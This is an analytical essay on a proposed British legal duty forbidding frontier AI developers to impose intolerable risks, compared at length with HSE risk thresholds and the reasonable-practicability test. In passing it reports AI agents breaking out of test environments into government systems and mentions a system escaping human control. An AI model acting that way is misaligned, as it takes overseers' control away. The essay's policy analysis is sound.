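# An intolerable-risk standard for frontier AI developers: defining and enforcing a safety duty to society

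## The proposed duty and the questions it leaves open

An intolerable-risk duty is a proposed legal obligation on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It would require them to keep the danger their systems pose to the public below the level that society refuses to bear, but largely let them choose how. The proposal is British and fairly recent. Its wording comes from three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) suggested that the law should forbid companies to "impose intolerable risks on society in developing or deploying these systems".

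"These systems" are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, images and other data, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The finished models can write software, answer questions about chemistry or operate a computer for someone. Developers don't design these abilities individually, so they often have to test a new model to find out what it can do. Few companies have the money and expertise to build frontier models; Ritchie and colleagues list Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta.

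### The 2025 proposal

The duty takes up one line in a long chapter on British AI policy, as the first of three obligations. The second, on cybersecurity, would require companies to take measures against the theft of their models. A thief who copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model has the whole product and can work on removing its safeguards at leisure. The third, on transparency, would require companies to give relevant information to regulators, firms that build on their models, and users.

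All three deliberately leave the method open, so Parliament would set what companies must achieve and the companies would work out how. The term "intolerable risk" would already be familiar to them. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, 16 major companies promised to set out thresholds for it, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).

Ritchie and colleagues suggest using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers the law covers. The regime could apply above 10^26 operations, or to any model within a factor of ten of the largest one at the time. A fixed threshold would cover more and more developers as computation gets cheaper, while a relative one would continue to cover only the leaders. But a relative threshold would also release a model from the duty once a rival had trained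 one more than ten times larger, even though the older model would be no safer than before. They expect to need other measures as well, such as the number of users or the presence of particular dangerous abilities. Newer "reasoning" models gain much of their performance from computation during use, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

An independent regulator with technical expertise and enforcement powers would apply the proposed duty. Ritchie and colleagues lean towards keeping it separate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but cannot compel companies to act.

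### Hazard, risk and what remains

The chapter does not define "intolerable", and defining it requires some terms from safety engineering. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk combines the chance that a hazard will cause harm with how bad that harm would be. A model that can guide a user through growing a dangerous virus is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who can access the model, whether users can bypass its refusals, and whether someone with the instructions also has a laboratory and the skill to use it.

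A limit on catastrophic risk usually takes the form of a risk threshold, which pairs a severity with the highest probability allowed for it over a stated period. The two are kept separate because multiplying them, the simplest way to combine them, treats very different risks as equal. For example, a hypothetical one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people gives an expected 100 deaths a year, the same as a machine that reliably kills 100 people every year. Hardly anyone regards these as the same problem. Society can notice the deaths from the machine, compensate the families and fix it. The catastrophe may destroy the institutions that would respond to it, and gives no warning in the years when nothing happens.

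Risk above the line is intolerable, and the activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless the company reduces the risk. Society tolerates risk below the line in return for a benefit, provided the company reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable. British workplace safety regulators have used these two categories for decades.

The number a company reports also depends on whether it measures residual or marginal risk. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the tools and models that people can already get. Suppose (invented numbers again) that releasing a new model with no safeguards would put the chance of some catastrophe at 1% a year, and that refusals, monitoring and limits on access reduce this to a residual risk of 0.1%. If older models and the open internet would have left the chance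 at 0.08% anyway, the marginal risk is 0.02%.

A developer will prefer the second figure, the risk its model adds to what already exists. That figure is fair to consider, since banning a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But the baseline rises with each riskier release. If five developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total keeps climbing. The word "impose" in the proposed duty could refer to either figure, so a regulator would have to choose one.

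### A standard with a rule around it

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what the law requires, from standards, which leave that to be worked out case by case. British road law has both, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour and a duty to drive with due care. The 2025 proposal also combines them, using a rule about compute to determine which developers are covered and a standard about intolerable risk to define their duty.

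The argument for a standard is that nobody can yet write good rules. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute recommended that Parliament keep thresholds, testing methods and reporting formats largely out of primary legislation, on the grounds that researchers had not settled how to evaluate these models and that any number would soon be outdated. That still seems right about the numbers. But under a standard, a company cannot be sure beforehand whether it complies, and if no public body decides what the standard requires, the companies will decide for themselves. This has already happened with the voluntary promises. Developers told MPs this autumn that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an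 AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Models that never leave the building

The proposed duty covers developing a model as well as deploying it. This goes further than product safety law, which mostly applies once a company puts a product on the market. A frontier developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it, to write the company's own code, run experiments and help build the model's successor. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could act outside the limits its operators set, even if it has no customers.

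By late 2026 there was evidence to support this worry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, AISI said that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", with evidence that this speeds up development. The Prime Minister read the letter out in an exchange printed in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A law that applied only at release would be late to cover models like these, and would never cover some of them.

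The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. The development half of the duty would therefore apply directly only to work done in Britain, above all at Google DeepMind in London. A British regulator could do little more about a laboratory in California than make good conduct during development a condition of selling in Britain.

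### Four questions

A standard this open is worth as much as the answers that someone gives to four questions.

1. **Which harm?** The candidates run from mass deaths through the failure of a banking system to lasting injury to individual users. A duty to "society" suggests the large end, without saying how large.
2. **How likely?** A limit needs a probability and a period, or else some substitute that people can observe, such as a list of abilities that a model must not have without set safeguards.
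3. **Judged by whom?** The company, an outside auditor, a regulator, a minister or a court could each decide whether a risk is intolerable, and before or after the event.
4. **With what consequence?** A breach might bring a request for more paperwork, a fine, a halt to training, or prison.

The 2025 proposal partly answers the last two questions, since it includes a regulator and enforcement action, but it does not answer the first two, which are also the ones people disagree about most. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards and put missing definitions of harms and risk thresholds first. The committee did answer the third question, at least in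 principle, by saying that Government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. According to the Society for Computers & Law, AISI would supply evidence and a regulator would handle enforcement.

### Models or uses

The oldest objection is that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the underlying technology. British governments held this view for years, and existing regulators still apply it in their own sectors. Ritchie and colleagues reply that most safety law regulates both the technology and its use. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots are each responsible for their own part in keeping flights safe.

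In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay addressed to the incoming government, Ritchie argues that a requirement for models to resist attempts to talk them out of their safeguards is more practical to impose once on a few developers than on thousands of businesses that bought access and cannot change the model. Some harms also have no responsible user to regulate, such as a system that escapes human control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, came to a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It complained that large developers pass liability down to weaker firms, and concluded that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

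Part of the objection remains valid. The Tony Blair Institute points out that many risks depend on how a business builds a model into a larger system and who then uses it, so testing a model before release will miss some of them. A duty on the company can address these risks better than a test can, because the company can monitor what happens after release and act. The comparison with medicines also makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Drug regulators have clinical trials that measure outcomes in people, but nobody has an equivalent trial for the chance that a model helps to cause a pandemic.

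### A small market

Ritchie and colleagues take more seriously the objection that companies can leave Britain or never come. Some developers may prefer to withdraw rather than meet a demand they do not already meet elsewhere, and the EU's larger market makes it much better placed to set terms that companies then follow everywhere. They suggest asking for little that is new, by making the Seoul promises and the EU's requirements enforceable. This keeps the cost of compliance low, but it also ties the British limit to whatever companies have already accepted, which is awkward for a limit meant to hold regardless of the benefits.

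There is a little evidence on how often developers hold models back. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI in which 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all; for the EU the figure was 11%. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction, but Britain has never had a frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The gap between the two figures is a better guide to how many releases a law might delay or prevent, though a rough one, because the EU differs from Britain in other laws too.

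The same three authors expect most of the economic value of AI to go to the people and firms that use it, so they want Britain to worry more about adoption than about developers' comfort. This is reasonable, but adoption requires access, which Smith fears is at risk.

It is also unclear what a British refusal would achieve. The Tony Blair Institute argued that measures that only slow or restrict deployment in the UK do little for safety, because most development happens elsewhere. Ritchie partly concedes this for the worst cases, since a virus made with the help of an American model would not stop at the border. But he replies that a refusal would keep out other harms, such as a chatbot that is too easily drawn into sexual conversation with a child, and that a country able to refuse a model has something to bargain with. He also doubts that access to the same model would save Britain in a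 pandemic, because making a killer virus is easier than stopping one. His reply is convincing for harms to individual users, but for catastrophes it depends on how much bargaining power Britain has, which is unknown.

### Should AISI be the regulator?

Some people would rather give the job to AISI. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney, in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), called for Parliament to put the institute on a statutory footing with regulatory powers. This is attractive because AISI already has the experts and the money. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A second body would have to compete with AISI for the same small pool of staff.

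The Tony Blair Institute made the fullest case against making AISI the regulator. It compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which people trust because it measures things and doesn't punish anyone. Developers voluntarily show AISI their unreleased models, and would be more hesitant to do so if it could fine them. Ritchie and colleagues add that this argument is stronger if the Trump administration treats foreign regulation of American models as overreach. They would have AISI advise the regulator but remain separate from it, much as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise to the rest of government.

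A harder objection is that any frontier regulator, even one housed separately from AISI, would make companies wary of AISI. Ritchie proposes strict limits on what the two bodies share and notes that companies already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. He is at least as worried about the present arrangement, in which a warning from AISI about a danger may become evidence in a later negligence claim against the company that received it. Voluntary access has also failed before. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release.

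Separating AISI from the regulator creates a problem that supporters of the separation tend to overlook. If AISI may not share what it learns, the regulator must repeat the tests or do without some of the best evidence in the country. If AISI does share, companies have almost as much reason to be cautious with it as they would if it were the regulator. The Blair Institute's own stopgap, in which ministers would impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, would give companies that reason for caution. A legal right to test models before release would ease the problem because access would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The lack of such a right is second on the MPs' list of gaps.

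### A licence or a ban

Other critics think a duty is far too weak. Under a duty, a company decides for itself that its model is safe enough to release, and answers to the regulator if it judged badly. Under a licensing system, it can't go ahead until an official agrees. If a harm can't be undone, holding the company to account afterwards does little good. Medicines, the favourite comparison of the duty's supporters, are licensed. The difference may be smaller in practice, though. Ritchie now asks for mandatory testing before deployment, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants safety evidence before release and a power to stop it. Together, these requirements would make up most of a licensing system.

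ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, went further and drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is much more specific on the four questions than the 2025 proposal. The harm is serious damage to national security by a system able to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. On likelihood, the offence covers anyone who intends to develop such a system or recklessly runs a "substantial risk" of doing so. A court would presume that risk once a developer's work had materially improved certain skills, including hacking and the manipulation of people without meaningful human direction. Ministers would prescribe precautions and courts would decide guilt. Individuals could go to prison for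 life, companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the model.

The draft also rules out any defence that the work was meant to produce benefits, which applies the idea of intolerable risk literally. The presumption could bring a good deal of ordinary progress under suspicion, because a model that gets better at programming will probably also get better at breaking into computers. A separate clause makes it an offence to pursue AI research that AI systems carry out with material autonomy, which the leading laboratories are moving towards now. The ban would apply only within the United Kingdom, though the government would have a duty to seek an international agreement to cover other countries. The bill is unlikely to pass because private members' bills very rarely become law without government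 support, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

### Where British policy stands

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in softer words. Ministers also promised a consultation "shortly", but Olney was still asking for it in September 2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing American investment may explain the delay.

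Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted the *Financial Times*'s judgement that AI was "largely peripheral" for him at first. Ritchie's essay urged him to keep the manifesto promise and cited a poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator. People who favour a regulator in general may feel differently once it takes away a product they use. On 14 September, the human rights committee reported that no single body coordinates AI regulation and called for immediate action. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

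That same month, ministers tabled a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure about protecting essential services. Smith, who describes the clause with some alarm, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise refusal if, for example, an energy company relied on the model. The clause would give the government real powers over developers without stating what level of risk is too high.

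On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its ten gaps and called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, with a bill in the next parliamentary session. Twelve days later, Burnham gave a partial answer. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be sufficient. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his offer of a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 countries will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would rest on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from bad actors. He promised to pass the cyber bill but announced no bill on frontier developers and no regulator for them. He asked the companies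 to be transparent and to work with AISI, but they remain free to decline.

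## British health and safety law, where a general duty meets a numerical limit

Safety duties are compulsory in older dangerous trades. In Britain, anyone who runs a chemical works, a building site or a fairground owes a legal duty to the people it might hurt, under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the main regulator that enforces the Act. This is the closest working model for the 2025 proposal by Ritchie and colleagues, and the wording is similar. One aim of HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, was to assure the public that industry "will not be allowed to impose intolerable risks on people". The 2025 proposal uses "society" instead of "people".

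The general duties in the Act contain no numerical limit. HSE supplied the numbers later, in guidance that does not bind a court.

### A duty to outsiders

Section 3 requires every employer to run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Parliament did not list the hazards or the precautions, so the same duty covers a crane over a pavement and a virus in a laboratory. The duty is so broad that HSE needed a policy, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* (2025), to help inspectors choose which suspected breaches to investigate.

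An employer can be convicted even if nobody has been hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over bacteria in the museum's cooling towers. The judges held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to show that any passer-by had breathed the bacteria in.

On a plain reading, section 3 might already cover a frontier AI developer with a laboratory in London, because the developer is an employer and its models could affect the health of people who don't work for it. HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* requires that the risk arise from the conduct of the business, and whether it does depends on the facts of each case. But a prosecutor would have to trace the risk from the model, through a criminal who misuses it, to the public, and HSE shows no sign of planning to attempt this. HSE describes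 its role in AI mainly as regulating AI used at work and in workplace machinery, and plans new guidance on this for 2026/27.

### Who has to prove what

In R v Chargot (2008), which concerned a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove that the employer did not achieve the result the Act requires. Under section 3, this means showing that the business exposed outsiders to a material risk rather than a trivial or fanciful one. The prosecution does not have to identify the precaution that the employer should have taken.

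Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, a company that argues it did everything reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This reverses the usual burden of proof in criminal law. In 1975 an MP asked the government to change the rule, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. According to Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, he reasoned that defendants would already have considered what was practicable, since the Act obliged them to. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in Davies v Health and Safety Executive (2002), which appears to have settled a conflict between earlier rulings, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*.

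A reversed burden of proof would matter even more for AI, because a frontier developer has the test results, the internal warnings and most of the people who understand the model. Without it, a prosecutor might never be able to prove that a missing safeguard would have worked. Under section 40, the developer would have to explain why it left the safeguard out.

But section 40 only applies to duties qualified by words like "reasonably practicable". The 2025 wording, a duty not to impose intolerable risks, has no such qualification. If Parliament made breach of that duty a criminal offence without a provision like section 40, the prosecution would have to prove the hardest part of the case, that the risk was intolerable.

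### Notices, fines and permissions

HSE says most enforcement is advice or a letter. If that isn't enough, an inspector can serve a notice without going to court first. An improvement notice requires the company to fix a problem, and a prohibition notice requires it to stop a dangerous activity. The company can appeal, but ignoring a notice is a crime.

HSE's prosecutions led to over 300 convictions in 2024/25. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences of up to two years, but the fines can be modest for a large company. Esso, for example, received a £1 million fine after about 2,400kg of highly flammable gas escaped from its Fawley refinery. The company had not dealt with long-standing corrosion in a steel tower (HSE press notices, *Waste company fined £300,150 after teenager fractures leg in unguarded conveyor*, 2026).

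Some activities need HSE's consent before they start. In certain high-hazard industries, the operator must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough. British safety law therefore applies a general duty to everyone and also requires permission for the most dangerous activities, whereas some critics of the 2025 proposal would like Parliament to choose between a duty and a licence for AI.

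### Reasonably practicable

The test at the centre of the Act comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The employer may leave a precaution out only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between them, so a precaution is still compulsory when its burden slightly outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

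How gross is gross? UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association, turns the test into a sum. The company divides the cost of the precaution by the value of its benefits, and may leave it out if the answer exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor can start anywhere above 1. HSE believes that it should rise with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case law considers the question, and it has never published a formula. The guidance is "not totally clear", as Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP*, a set of slides for the pipeline industry, puts it with some restraint. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test.)

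HSE is firmer about what counts as a cost. A company may include installation, maintenance, lost productivity and temporary shutdowns, and must subtract whatever the precaution saves it. It may not argue that it can't afford the precaution or that the project would stop being viable, because HSE holds rich and poor companies to the same standard. Under the same rule, a small AI developer could not justify weaker safeguards by saying it lacked the money for stronger ones.

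In practice, inspectors rarely calculate whether a risk justifies the cost of reducing it. HSE probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with established good practice, on the assumption that someone weighed risk against cost when the practice was adopted. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. HSE also warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough. That warning would be useful to an AI regulator, because a handful of laboratories can easily make a practice universal by copying one another's safeguards.

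### Three regions of risk

Reasonable practicability determines when a company may stop adding precautions, but it sets no limit on the risk that remains. In the 1980s, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the government explain what risks it considered tolerable. HSE published its first answer in February 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

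HSE pictures risk as a triangle, widest at the top, with three regions. The top region holds intolerable (or "unacceptable") risks, though HSE may allow an activity there for exceptional reasons. The middle region holds tolerable risks, which the company must reduce and periodically review. The bottom region holds broadly acceptable risks, which are small enough that HSE would not usually ask for further precautions, though the company must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

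For a worker, the top region begins at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. For a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", it begins at 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, and over the late 1990s the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year. HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. Public concern usually forces action well before the limits on individual risk do.

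HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site beside a housing estate, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on ministers' judgment about the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Reports on the danger there had gone to Parliament, and ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

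HSE can also find a risk intolerable without using a numerical limit. It considers a ban where a risk is so high and so hard to control that no reasonable precaution can be relied on to work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine on this basis in 1967. The chemical is a potent carcinogen that passes straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very difficult to prevent. HSE also considers a ban where experts think the precautions are adequate but society, through its democratic processes, does not. One of the few examples HSE gives is the rules against employing under-18s in lead smelting.

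These two grounds for a ban fit frontier AI better than numerical limits do. A regulator could investigate whether anyone has a safeguard they can justifiably trust, even when nobody can estimate the probability of disaster. The drawback is that "confidence" leaves a lot of room for argument, and companies tend to be more confident than their critics.

### Which numbers are law

Nuclear sites have their own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's framework centres on the tolerability of risk, and its Safety Assessment Principles contain a stricter version of the societal criterion. At a new site, accidents that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, should have a total frequency of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The principles also set an objective of 1 in 10 million a year, below which inspectors need not press for improvements. For the risk of death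 to someone living off the site, the two levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year.

| Limit | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | Death of an individual worker | HSE guidance |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of an individual member of the public | HSE guidance |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | HSE guidance |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more | ONR guidance |
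| 20 millisieverts a year | Radiation dose to an adult worker | Law |
| 1 millisievert a year | Radiation dose to a member of the public | Law |

All the limits on the probability of death are guidance, and Parliament has never made it an offence to exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE calls its figures "guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the principles behind them, although it is reviewing the advice it gives inspectors on reasonable practicability.

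By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 50-person criterion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites of this kind and stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was purely societal. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and might make larger ones when old plant wore out. This was a very lenient policy for risks that were intolerable under HSE's own criterion. By contrast, HSE's general advice is that inspectors should take the risk of many simultaneous deaths into account in every judgement of gross disproportion.

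Radiation law shows how a general duty and a numerical limit can work well together. Under the 1999 regulations described in HSE's *Enforcement management model (EMM)*, an employer had to reduce radiation exposure as far as was reasonably practicable and also comply with fixed dose limits. The 2017 regulations that replaced them have the same structure. An employer must meet the dose limits even if compliance is expensive, and must reduce exposure further where that is reasonably practicable. The limits are enforceable because people can measure a dose, which they can't do for the annual probability of a catastrophe.

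The 2025 AI proposal would therefore put the upper limit on risk into statute, which is unusual in British safety law. The 1974 Act contains only the duty to reduce risk. The proposal's single line includes no duty to reduce a risk that is already tolerable.

### A £10 million precaution

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. This risk is within HSE's societal criterion. For £10 million, the operator could install equipment that cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000. Does the law require the operator to install it?

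The cost test needs a value for each death that the equipment would prevent. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure borrowed from road safety. Goodfellow gives £1,336,800 for 2003 and, after inflation, about £2 million now. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that £1 million is the price of a life.

The equipment lowers the annual chance of the accident by 0.00009. Since the accident would kill 50 people, this prevents 0.0045 deaths a year, or one every 222 years. Valuing each prevented death at £2 million gives a benefit of £9,000 a year, or £360,000 over 40 years of operation, before discounting future benefits. The equipment costs nearly 28 times as much. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have to spend at most £3.6 million.

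The operator would also have to subtract its own avoided losses from the cost of the equipment. The inquiry into the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot put the economic damage at £1 billion. If an accident at this plant would cost the operator that much, the equipment would save it another £3.6 million on average over the 40 years. The net cost of £6.4 million is still about 18 times the value of the lives. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* recommends testing whether a conclusion still holds with different values for each harm. With a factor of 10 and those avoided losses, the test would require the equipment only if the value of a prevented death rose to about £3.6 million. Unless the equipment is already good practice, the operator can probably leave it out.

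Suppose the plant had started at a 1 in 1,000 chance and the same money had reduced it to 1 in 10,000. Counting only the value of lives, the equipment would cost just under three times its benefit, and the two sides could argue for months about whether that is grossly disproportionate. Under the societal criterion they would not need to settle this, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths is intolerable and the operator should reduce it or stop operating.

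Suppose instead that the accident would kill ten million people, with the original probabilities. The same equipment would then prevent an average of 900 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £1.8 billion, and would pay for itself in about two days. The cost test would require it by a wide margin. The test therefore suits anyone who wants AI companies to buy cheap safeguards against enormous disasters.

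The difficulty comes when there is no cheap safeguard. Suppose the only way to remove the original 1 in 10,000 chance is to withdraw the product, at a cost of £60 billion a year. The risk amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, valued at £2 billion. The cost is 30 times the benefit, so the test would let the company carry on. HSE's advice to inspectors has a similar effect. If a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE says it could not use the test to reject that design and could only ask how to reduce the risks of going ahead.

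The cost test needs an absolute limit alongside it because it values each of ten million deaths as a separate road death. Nobody asked the people whose answers produced the £2 million figure what they would pay to avoid losing a seventh of the country at once.

HSE's limits would not rule out this case either. If all ten million victims were among Britain's roughly 70 million people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 70,000 a year, well inside the limit for the public. Taken literally, the 50-death criterion would also allow it, because 1 in 10,000 is below 1 in 5,000. HSE did not intend the criterion to be used that way, and refers to methods for adapting it to other numbers of deaths, which researchers have since tried to extend to AI catastrophes. ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people would rule the case out, because the risk is ten times the target. But that target,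 written for power stations, sets the same limit for an accident that kills a hundred people as for one that kills ten million.

### What carries over to AI

The British system has a good answer to AI companies' frequent argument that if they hold back, a less careful rival will take their place. HSE gives the example of a railway operator whose safety improvements might raise fares and so push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It says the operator need not consider this effect, because it controls only the fares and not the other influences on how people travel. The government can consider it when making policy. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to control the risks of its own model and leave the effect on competition between developers to ministers. This would also settle part of the dispute about marginal risk, since a developer could not excuse its own model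 by predicting what someone else would release.

HSE expects companies to consider unlikely events if the consequences are bad enough. For example, it would ask the operator of a major hazard plant to plan for a severe earthquake, but would not normally ask the owner of a well-built office block to do so. A company must also consider outside dangers that it can't prevent if it can limit their consequences. Theft of a model by a foreign state would seem to be such a danger.

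The risk estimates carry over less well to AI. Engineers at a nuclear plant can count how often valves and pumps have failed and combine the rates into a probability for the whole plant. HSE admits that some such estimates are little more than complex expert judgements with large margins of error, but even these start from components with a track record. A model has no equivalent parts, and each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and has only immature methods for anticipating misuse, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

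A power station also has a fixed location, and HSE has operators calculate the risk to hypothetical people in a fixed position relative to the hazard, such as a child who never leaves the nearest house. If that child is safe enough, so is everyone further away. This method doesn't work for a model that anyone with an internet connection can use, because no physical position marks out who is most at risk.

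A further problem is that HSE applies its societal criterion to each major activity separately. This makes sense for explosions in Essex and Cheshire, which would hit different towns, but the worst AI disasters would hit the same society whichever company caused them. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 in 100,000 annual risk of causing a pandemic, each could meet a limit set at that level while the country faced an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. A regulator would need to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers, and HSE has no established way of doing that.

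Inspection would be the easiest part of the British system to apply to AI developers in Britain. Inspectors with the expertise to understand the answers could demand test records and interview staff, much as they do at a refinery, but they could not do this at a laboratory in California.

### Criticisms and HSE's replies

The European Commission thought the test gave too much weight to cost. In Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05), it argued that European law made employers responsible for their workers' safety with only narrow exceptions, and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let British employers avoid that responsibility too easily. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not shown that European law required liability without fault or that the British test fell short of it. The court did not decide whether the test produces the right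 amount of safety. HSE argues that the requirement of gross disproportion already favours safety.

Uncertainty is the more serious problem for AI. HSE argues that demanding more safety as the risk increases also compensates for errors in the calculations. But it concedes in a footnote that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, and an AI regulator would spend most of its time on such events. Doubling a figure to allow for error helps if the estimate is out by a factor of two, but not much if nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

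HSE has a different procedure for events whose likelihood is uncertain. The less is known about the likelihood, the more the assessment should concentrate on the consequences, and at the extreme it assumes that the event will happen. This is a sound way to decide which safeguards to require, and a regulator for frontier AI could use it for that. The regulator would need a different test for whether to allow an activity at all, because this one would forbid almost any activity for which someone could describe a possible catastrophe.

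Some critics also object that companies apply HSE's numbers mechanically. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, consultants who work with such targets, make this criticism in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE says it wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people* to explain its own decisions, and that companies may borrow the approach only if they allow for the difference in context. This is fair, but a regulator that publishes a number should expect companies to aim for it.

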